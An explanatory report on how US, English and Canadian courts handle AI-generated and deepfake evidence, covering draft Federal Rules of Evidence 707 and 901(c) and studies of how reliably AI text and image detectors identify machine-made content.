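Federal judges also have a new chapter on AI in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the handbook mentioned earlier. The chapter can help a judge decide what to test, but it is only guidance and does not require a judge to test anything when a lay witness presents AI output.

### The first draft of Rule 707

The committee considered adding a clause on machine-generated evidence to Rule 702 but decided against it, because that rule had changed only in 2023 and applies to every field. It instead drafted a new Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. Under the draft, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements whenever the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

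The committee published the draft partly to find out whether anyone needed it, without presuming it would adopt it. It held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire As Judges Get Deepfakes Survey*, reported "extensive concerns" at the first hearing. Opposition was stronger at the second, though Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, judged the criticism constructive enough to improve the rule's chances. Of the 59 written comments the committee had by the February deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), in the agenda book for its May meeting, put the total at more than 70, presumably because some comments came in late.

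The Justice Department opposed having a Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the May meeting that the problem of litigants offering AI evidence without experts had not yet arisen, and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that investigators use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if investigators then feed it into an AI tool that looks for patterns and infers relationships, the tool is doing an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has been involved in the rule from the beginning, pointed out that a judge today could admit that analysis through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny. The American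 Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought it was time for the rule.

Rule 611 is a weak answer to Roth because it lets a judge ask for an expert but does not require it. Before the 2023 amendment, many judges did not even do the screening that Rule 702 required. Prosecutors and defenders disagree about how common the problem is, perhaps partly because prosecutors often offer this kind of evidence and defenders have to answer it.

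Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover faxes, emails and data extracted from phones. Some wanted standards for AI evidence that were separate from Rule 702. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee as its reporter, rejected that idea because the same output would then face one test when an expert presented it and another when it was offered without one. Some opponents feared that the rule would make things worse by giving parties a recognised way to offer AI evidence without an expert.

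### The redraft

Capra brought three revised versions to the May meeting. The strictest would have required an expert both to satisfy the judge and to testify before the jury, which would have left Rule 707 doing little that Rule 702 does not already do. Another required an expert only to satisfy the judge. The committee preferred a more flexible version, with these terms:

- The proponent must meet Rule 702's four requirements, which the draft now writes out in full.
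- An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule does not cover facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as distances on Google Maps.
- "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning Congress gave it in a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define.

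Several points in the draft committee note address failures familiar from forensic science. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They should also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether those people and the opposing party can get access to it. For the administrator's detector, a judge following the note would ask who had tested it on essays like the accused student's and whether the student's expert could run it.

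Often nobody can explain how an AI system reached a particular result. The committee would have judges exclude such output in most cases, but the proponent could get it admitted with expert testimony on how the developers trained the system and with studies showing a low error rate. These studies would be equivalent to PCAST's black-box studies. The committee did not say how low the error rate must be.

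The redraft still has two problems. The first is that an expert could satisfy the judge, perhaps by affidavit, and never appear before the jury, which would then hear a machine's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine. To address this, the committee suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes. The second problem is the definition of AI. Shapiro objected that it differs from the Justice Department's own and that many technologies common in court mix AI with other software. Taken literally, the statutory wording covers a car's automatic brakes, and the redraft no longer exempts simple instruments. Lawyers would probably argue about what counts as AI before they addressed reliability.

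The changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment. The committee decided not to start one in May and agreed unanimously to present the redraft to technical experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting.

### Draft Rule 901(c): who must prove that a recording is real?

Rule 707 deals with output that everyone accepts came from AI. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) deals with an item that one party offers as genuine and the other calls a deepfake. Take the recorded phone call from earlier, which a friend of the speaker authenticates by recognising the voice. Under the draft, a dispute over it would go like this:

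1. The party challenging the call gives reasonable notice before trial and presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. Simply calling it a deepfake does not count.
2. If the judge finds that showing sufficient, the burden shifts to the party offering the call, who must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The friend's testimony would not ordinarily be enough.
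3. If the judge admits the call, the challenger can still try to convince the jury that it is fake.

If the challenger fails at the start, the ordinary low standard of Rule 901 applies and the friend's word will do.

The main innovation is in step 2. Once a challenger has made a credible case, the judge would have to find that the call is genuine, not merely that a jury could find it so. Capra described two cases that would have come out differently under this rule. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake that the proponent had not sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making proponents disprove fakery every time. A federal court in Virginia let a witness authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge.

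At the May meeting, people worried both that the challenger's burden was too heavy and that it was too light. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances can reveal a fake, such as which device it came from or the other files stored around it. Furman thought a defendant might meet the burden quite easily, for instance with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Both worries could be justified, since an honest challenger who can't get the original file may have no evidence to offer, and a dishonest one could meet the burden by signing a false affidavit.

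In September Capra proposed adding to the note a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts eight such facts and observes that at most two concern what anyone can see or hear in the item itself. The others include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody, the absence of the original file, and the proponent's known use of AI tools. The party offering the recording will usually hold most of that information, so a challenger may need the opponent's files before making any showing.

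The draft also leaves open whether a detector's result could start an inquiry. Judges deciding preliminary questions are not bound by the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. A detector too unreliable for expert testimony might therefore help a challenger satisfy step 1, even though the jury would never hear its score.

Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee's parent body, asked why the special procedure should cover only generative AI, when judges have long dealt with forgery. Furman answered that AI fakes are very easy to make, very hard to detect, and unusually persuasive when jurors can see or hear them. But he wondered whether to cover every kind of fake, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was wary because that would unsettle the law on evidence such as social media posts. The draft's definition of generative AI comes from a 2023 executive order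 that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### How often do deepfakes come up?

At the committee's request, the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge and the judges of two specialist courts in January 2026. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 931 judges replied, or 45%. Only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the district and magistrate judges who had encountered such challenges said they arose in civil cases.

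The researchers could trace only four of the disputes the judges mentioned, and none of them includes a ruling on whether a challenged recording was fake. In one, the challenger's expert report came too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip of genuine footage. In a third case, the researchers found no dispute on the docket.

The fourth was a criminal case in Texas. An informant gave the federal government falsified audiovisual evidence, and the government obtained an indictment against an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation. The facts came out in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that the informant used generative AI.

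Some members of the committee took the low numbers as a reason to wait. But a survey of challenges leaves out every fake that nobody suspected, and the Texas case showed that a fabrication can do serious harm without anyone contesting it in court. The survey also left out state courts, where Brinsa reports that a Virginia judge thinks family cases have become a hotbed for fabricated images. The survey question did not cover invented documents or text messages, although draft Rule 901(c) would apply to both.

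The Texas case is still a poor argument for the draft rule. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries, so neither Rule 901(c) nor Rule 707 would have stopped the indictment. If the informant made the recordings without AI, Rule 901(c) would not have covered them at trial either.

Among judges with no experience of a deepfake challenge, 82% would require some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft does, and a narrow majority thought the rules should be amended.

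### After the October meeting

*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporations and defence lawyers, said the autumn symposium was meant to decide whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to write them. The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. OpenAI warned at the panel that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

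Neither draft is close to becoming law. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa described Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. The redrafted Rule 707 still needs a second round of public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI.

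Even if the committee now decided to adopt Rule 901(c), the rule would take years to come into force. Furman told the May meeting that it could not do so before December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. The committee did not publish it, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest date. The committee has said it would keep a finished text in reserve and act on it if the need became clear. That would save drafting time, but the rule would still need public comment and approvals.

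### England and Canada

England once had a rule similar to Rule 707. From the mid-1980s, a party offering a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, thought the requirement a needless burden, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. That left courts with an older presumption that a machine was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

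The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, built by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches, mostly of theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. A defendant who suspected the software needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

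The presumption was not the only cause of the scandal, since the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. But a rule that makes people find the fault in a machine they can't inspect gives them little protection when the machine's owner withholds what it knows. The redrafted Rule 707 avoids this problem by putting the burden on the party offering the output. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) does not, because the challenger must produce evidence about a file that someone else may hold.

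Canada has mostly relied on existing law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes the Council's non-binding guidance to judges on applying familiar principles, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination, to material that may be synthetic. The Council warns about the "liar's dividend", meaning that widespread fakery makes it easier to disown a genuine recording. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

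Ontario has also drafted rules for civil cases. Like the American drafts, they separate output that a party acknowledges is AI-generated from items that the other side alleges are fake, and they would require a party relying on acknowledged AI output to show that it is valid and reliable.

### Treating the machine's output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, an American law professor, has instead proposed treating AI output as hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The federal definition covers only statements by a person, so a machine's output currently falls outside it. If the ban extended to AI, courts would exclude a detector's score unless an exception applied, whereas under Rule 707 a judge would admit the score after finding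 it reliable.

Judges who don't want to assess software might welcome that. The committee thought the hearsay rules were unsuitable because the remedy for hearsay is to question the speaker in court, and nobody can question an AI process. But a party who can't produce the speaker normally loses the evidence, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The exceptions to the hearsay rules are a bigger problem, because lawmakers designed them for human statements. One exception admits records that a business makes routinely. A university that ran every essay through a detector might argue that the scores were business records. The other side could object that the method was untrustworthy, but the university would not have to prove the detector's accuracy first.

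Experts may also rely on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably rely on the same kind of information. Under Bellin's approach, then, a party who wanted to use a detector's result could hire an expert to give an opinion based on it. That expert would have to satisfy Rule 702, much as under the redrafted Rule 707.

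## Can a text detector prove that AI wrote a document?

An expert who brings a detector's score into court has to show how the software works and how often it is wrong. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag writing that people wrote without AI. But a flag does little to show whether AI wrote a document or only polished it, and a writer who wants to hide the use of AI usually can.

### How detectors work

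Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each possible next word, and when it writes it mostly picks probable ones. To check a text of *n* words, the detector runs it through such a model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

average log-likelihood = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(word 1) + … + log *p*(word *n*)]

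where each probability takes account of the words that came before. A higher average means a more predictable text, which the detector treats as a sign of AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this as the simplest method of detection.

People write predictable prose too, especially when they work in a second language and keep to common words. Fame can also make a text predictable. According to *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), commercial detectors have scored a Chinese classic by Wang Bo, from 675, as more than 50% AI. A possible reason is that a model trained on many copies of a famous work gives every word in it a high probability.

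Newer versions of this method compare the predictions of two related models, to adjust for subjects on which anyone's writing would be hard to predict. They still do badly on some material. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested four free detectors, including one of this kind, on scientific abstracts that AI models had rewritten. When set to flag 1% of human abstracts, all four missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

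The leading commercial products use trained classifiers. Developers collect human and AI texts, label them, and adjust a neural network until it can tell them apart. GPTZero's developers train on text from several AI models. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts so that the network can't rely on differences in topic. The finished network contains no list of rules that an expert could read to a jury. Detectors often add a line-by-line breakdown, according to the University of Kentucky CELT's *AI Detectors*, but it comes from the same software, so it does not independently confirm the overall score.

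### What "76% AI" means

The meaning of a detector's percentage depends on the product. Turnitin, which many universities use, estimates how much of the text AI wrote, so a score of 76% on a 1,000-word essay would mean an estimated 760 or so AI-written words. GPTZero estimates the probability of each of three categories (AI-written, human-written or a mixture) and then assigns the text to the most probable one.

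Even a probability score is not the chance that a particular student used AI, because it depends on the share of AI-written essays in the collection used to tune the detector. Suppose a developer tunes a detector on equal numbers of human and AI essays, and 76% of the essays that score "76%" in that collection are AI-written. The odds for those essays are 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. Because the collection was evenly split, the prior odds were 1 to 1, so the factor of 3.2 comes entirely from the score. In a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 3.2 gives about 0.35 to 1, or a 26% chance that an essay with the same score is AI-written.

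To turn a score into an accusation, someone has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more innocent writers. Nakajima and Mizuno built their own detectors and set each threshold at the score that only 1% of untouched human abstracts exceeded. Moving the threshold of a commercial tool may change little. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of AI rewrites it missed rose from 10.5% to 13.8%, while the share of recent published abstracts it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%. Most scores evidently lie close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold would spare few people from accusation.

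### How often detectors flag human writing

For years the best-known result on text detectors came from a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. They ran publicly available detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam, and the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* says that two discrimination claims now in the courts rest mainly on this figure. But the dataset was small, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out, and the detectors date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, so the result is poor evidence about the products that universities buy today.

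The most useful recent test is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which uses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each application contained at least five essays, typically of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 wrote their essays before ChatGPT existed, and the 2022 deadline was one day after its release, so nearly every essay from those years that was flagged as AI-written was a false positive.

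| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The low rates hold only for the "AI" label. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well raises Pangram's false positives more than tenfold. The researchers found no sign that international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, were falsely flagged more often. That is good evidence against a general bias in current tools, but applicants to a competitive master's programme in English write the language well, so the finding may not apply to struggling first-year students.

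Before testing the essays, the researchers removed headers, formatting and the text of the essay questions. That changed the label on 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A lecturer who pastes in a whole file, including the assignment question, is therefore not using the detector in the way that produced these error rates. PCAST would have called this a matter of validity as applied.

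False positives were also rare in other tests. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 abstracts from a leading American science journal, all published between 2009 and 2018, through Pangram, and it flagged one. The 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.11%. Karr and colleagues ran 306 abstracts from 2013–15 through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two products classified 200 human texts correctly. By the 3/*n* rule, those results are compatible with false positive rates of up to 1% and 1.5%, respectively. Published abstracts may also make a detector look more accurate than it is, since a vendor could have trained on them as examples of human writing. The admissions essays are better evidence because they were unpublished.

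Chatbots are much worse than dedicated detectors at identifying AI-written text. Karr and colleagues also had GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model, judge the 2013–15 abstracts, and it flagged 46.7% of them as AI-written. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether a student cheated will get an answer close to random guessing.

### From a flag to a probability

The base rate still matters for a detector that wrongly flags fewer human texts than the earlier hypothetical one. If it flags only 1% of human texts and catches 90% of AI texts, about 91% of its flags are correct when one text in ten is AI-written, but only about 48% are correct when one in a hundred is.

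False positives matter less in places where AI use is now very common. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the essays that Isley and colleagues collected in 2025, although the programme had forbidden AI. If GPTZero's false positive rate was still at most 0.3%, no more than about 1% of that year's flags were false. False flags could make up a much larger share where AI use is rare, such as when students write in class from notes.

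The risk of a false positive grows with the number of essays a student submits. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits five essays has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of having at least one flagged. In a class of 30 such students, the chance that at least one essay is flagged is 78%.

The admissions data can help test whether false flags are independent. In 2020, Pangram labeled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "mixed". Five independent chances at that rate would give 6.8% of applicants at least one flag, and 6.3% actually had one. For 2022, the expected figure is 13.2% and the actual figure was 11.9%. False flags therefore fell almost at random, though a few writers may have been prone to repeated flags. For those writers, a second flag adds much less evidence than the first.

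A false positive also becomes more likely when someone runs one essay through several detectors and acts on any positive result. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 of their own detectors in this way, each set to a 1% false positive rate, and the combination flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts.

### Edited and disguised writing

A detector can correctly flag AI use in a document without proving that AI wrote it, because it may also flag text that AI only refined. Karr and colleagues had an AI model refine the prose of 642 published abstracts and write new abstracts from the full articles. Pangram flagged about 97% of the abstracts the model wrote, but also 64% of the refined older abstracts and 80% of the refined recent ones. GPTZero flagged about 85% of the abstracts the model wrote and 38% to 49% of the refined ones.

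The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative explanation the flag is tested against. A Pangram flag can have a likelihood ratio of several hundred when the question is whether AI touched a text at all. These figures give a ratio between 1.2 and 2.2 when the question is whether AI drafted the text or only rewrote the author's own draft. Someone who thought those two explanations equally likely before the flag should put the chance that AI drafted the text at only 55% to 69% afterwards. GPTZero's "AI written" label doesn't separate the two, because it includes human text that AI has rewritten. The instruction to the model was broader than a grammar check, so these results don't show how often a simple spelling correction draws a flag.

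Many universities allow help with language but forbid AI drafting, and a detector can't enforce that distinction. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reaches the same conclusion about peer reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* reports that most detectors also perform poorly on essays that a person and an AI wrote together, and suggests keystroke logs or recordings of the writing session as extra evidence.

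Writers can buy a "humanizer", software that rewords AI text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of them. They did not check whether the reworded abstracts still meant the same thing. Still, a student who openly has AI tidy a draft is now more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it.

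Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. They take this as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. They may be right, but neither product flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or at least use it more for prose.

### New models

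A detector's miss rate can change as soon as a company releases a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new version from them. They then trained detectors on text from a company's older models and tested them on text from its next one, as would happen in practice.

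For 18 of the 20 models that could be tested this way, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These two models differed most from their predecessors in word choice. Updating a detector can also make it worse at catching older models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

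Pangram, a detector that its vendor updates, detected 93.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but only 20.2% of Muse-Glimmer's. It missed 45.2% of all rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. Even for Muse-Glimmer, a flag is strong evidence that AI was used on the text, because dividing 20.2% by 0.11%, the upper limit on the false positive rate, gives a likelihood ratio of about 180.

The weight of a "human" verdict depends on which model is suspected. Pangram gave that label to 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites and to nearly all the human abstracts, so for a suspected Muse-Glimmer rewrite it lowers the odds of AI use by only about a fifth. For a suspected GPT-5 rewrite, it would cut the odds about fifteenfold. A student who offers a "human" verdict in defence therefore needs to know which model they are accused of using, which the accuser usually doesn't know.

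### Newby and Yang

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay in November 2024. He has autism and had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university programme for students with disabilities. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI, and his professor gave it zero. The professor did not treat the score alone as "conclusive proof", Newsday reported from the court papers. He also thought the essay was too advanced for a first-year student and noticed that it referred to works he had not assigned.

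Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero), and both labelled it human-written. The university's academic integrity officer still found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer then rejected his appeal.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. Her reasons were about how the university had handled the case:

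- The professor had since emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and had encouraged him to contest the finding. The judge thought this undermined the accusation.
- Adelphi had not let Newby bring an adviser, although its code of conduct promised one.
- The officer had not considered the two results in Newby's favour.
- The same officer had decided both the case and the appeal.

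The judge made no finding on Adelphi's argument that Turnitin was reliable and accurate. She only had to decide whether the university had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules. She also did not ask how often Grammarly's detector or ZeroGPT misses AI text, though the value of their results depends on that rate. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) notes that many outlets wrongly called this a federal case. It was decided by a state trial court, which New York calls its Supreme Court.

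The University of Minnesota won in federal court after expelling Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics. In August 2024, Yang sat an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. Four graders suspected him of using it and compared his answers with ChatGPT's. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) says they found near-identical examples and phrasing, with some exact matches. After a hearing, a panel unanimously found against Yang. The expulsion also ended his right to stay in the United States.

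*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel did not rely on detector evidence. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. A federal judge dismissed Yang's suit in October 2025 because he had received notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

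Fair procedure was the deciding issue in both cases, although lawyers sometimes contrast them, as Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* does, because only one professor used a detector. The evidence in Minnesota would also have been open to challenge under Rule 702. Matching phrases are weak evidence until someone counts how often honest students' answers to the same questions also resemble ChatGPT's. Exact matches are stronger evidence, but they need the same comparison.

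Relying on graders' judgment is no safer. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would rate the AI-labelled one as more AI-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Because GPTZero supplied the labels, the test measured agreement with GPTZero, but it gives no reason to prefer a professor's judgment to a good detector.

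No court appears to have ruled on whether a text detector's results are admissible under Rule 702 or Frye. University panels can act on a detector's score without applying the rules of evidence, and courts that review their decisions look mainly at procedure. Related rulings suggest how a judge might start to assess a detector. Bracewell (2025) describes a court that required AI-generated evidence to first pass the reliability test for expert testimony, and Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that experts who can't explain how an AI tool reached its result may not be allowed to testify.

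### The Daubert factors

Under Rule 702, courts should not let an expert conclude from a detector's flag that AI wrote a document. They might allow a narrower opinion that the text shows signs of AI and that the version of the software used flags fewer than a stated share of comparable human texts. Maryland's highest court drew a similar line for testimony about bullets in *Abruquah*.

The leading detectors meet the testing criterion. Researchers can run them on thousands of texts of known origin, whereas hair and bite-mark comparison went decades without testing on that scale. Vendors gave some of the academic testers free access but did not run the tests themselves.

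Peer review only partly supports the use of detectors as proof. Liang's paper appeared in a journal and Karr and colleagues' paper at a computing conference, but reviewers can check only the measurements, because the commercial products' networks and training data are secret. As with bullet lead analysis, publications about the measurement do not justify the accusation, which here requires a further step from evidence that AI was involved in a document to the conclusion that AI wrote it.

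The false positive rate is known and low for published abstracts and master's applications, but nobody has shown that it applies to first-year students or to writers with disabilities such as Newby's. The miss rate depends on which model the writer used. Each rate was also measured on only one version of a product. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, before their paper came out in October. Under the 2023 wording of Rule 702, an expert would have to show that the published rate still holds for the version that produced the score.

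Detectors fail on controlling standards because no common rule sets the threshold, the minimum length of a text or how to prepare it. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* describes universities where a student whose thesis scores above 20% may lose the degree, whereas the University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal that instructors must have evidence beyond a score. The paper also proposes that vendors publish independently audited error rates before anyone uses their tools for serious decisions. Such audits are needed, since the Federal Trade Commission has already acted against one vendor over its accuracy claims.

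General acceptance depends, as it always did under Frye, on who counts as the field, and a court would find more acceptance among people who use detectors than among people who study cheating. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity, told Michigan Public (2025) that his field regards the tools as "not fit for purpose". Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, doubts that current methods meet the Daubert standard, partly because of false positives among non-native writers, though the admissions study has since weakened that objection. Some institutions are nevertheless buying and using detectors. A Florida school district is spending more than $550,000 on a three-year contract with Turnitin, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to reject 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the submissions to one of its tracks.

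## Can image, audio and video detectors prove that a recording is fake?

The leading text detectors rarely flag writing that people did without AI, but interpreting a flag is difficult. With images, the bigger problem is that detectors miss fakes. In a recent test on the kind of photographs people submit in civil disputes, four general-purpose AI models never called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they caught only about 6% of the images from the strongest generator. A flag from such a tool can therefore be useful evidence that an image is fake, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that it is genuine.

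### Software scores and examiners' findings

An expert who tells a court that a video is fake may be relying on one of two quite different methods, and a report titled "forensic analysis" can mix them.

A classifier for recordings works like one for text. Developers train a network on real and fake examples, and the network returns a score without reasons that an expert could explain.

An examiner looks for something in the recording that could not be there if it were genuine, and can point to it. In a photograph lit by the sun, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads towards the sun's position in the picture. These lines should therefore all meet at one point, and if they don't, something is wrong with the picture. Examiners also check the file's compression for traces left by editing and re-saving. Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's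 sensor leave a faint, fixed pattern of noise in its pictures, so an examiner who has the camera can test whether it took the photograph. Examiners can date some sound recordings by matching the drifting hum of mains electricity to the power grid's records.

The opposing lawyer can check a shadow with a ruler, so an examiner's finding is much easier to cross-examine than a detector's score. But the examiner still has to decide which points to use on a blurred shadow and how far the lines may miss each other. In PCAST's terms, those choices make the method partly subjective, so it needs black-box studies. Nobody appears to have published one on the scale of the FBI's fingerprint study.

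An inconsistency also shows only that the file was processed in some way. Messaging apps recompress pictures and strip out their metadata, and phones merge several exposures and sharpen the result. The video in *Puloka* was full of pixels that software had generated, yet a bystander had filmed the shooting. Conversely, a staged scene shot on an ordinary phone would pass every test for AI and still deceive viewers.

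### Why a benchmark result doesn't carry over

A classifier learns whatever separates the real examples from the fake ones in its training set. Often that is a trace of how one family of generators builds an image, such as a faint repeating pattern. A generator that works differently may not leave that trace, and the classifier labels images without it as real. It can therefore classify genuine photographs perfectly while missing nearly all the fakes from such a generator.

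Developers have tried to fix this, with mixed results. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reviews several attempts. In one, researchers retrained a detector on each generator as it came out. This improved its results on generators it had not yet been trained on, but a major change in how generators work still reduced its accuracy. Another group modelled only genuine photographs and flagged images that differed from them. Detectors that look for visual artifacts did best on an older family of generators, while detectors built on general image-recognition networks coped better with newer ones.

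A classifier's published error rate is therefore specific to the generators tested, the date of the test and the way the testers handled the files. In a trial nobody knows which generator made the exhibit, if any did, and the file may have passed through several phones, so applying the published rate to the exhibit again raises the problem of *Joiner*'s analytical gap. The false positive rate has the same weakness because it depends on which genuine recordings the testers collected. A rate measured on clean studio voices is weak evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag a muffled call in a regional accent.

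### The SLED-1400 test

Tan and colleagues, at the Université de Montréal, built SLED-1400, a collection of the kinds of images that turn up in small civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, mouldy food, torn clothes, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. They chose 200 genuine photographs, 20 in each of ten categories, and left out any that looked professional. An AI model described each photograph in detail, and six image generators each made a new picture from each description, producing 1,200 fakes.

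They showed 136 adults without forensic training 20 images each, half of them genuine. Participants answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, and 64.8% of their other answers were correct. The researchers then gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models that accept images (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) and to three detectors built by academics. The table gives the share of images that each group called fake.

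| Source of the images | Lay people | Four general models, average | Best purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
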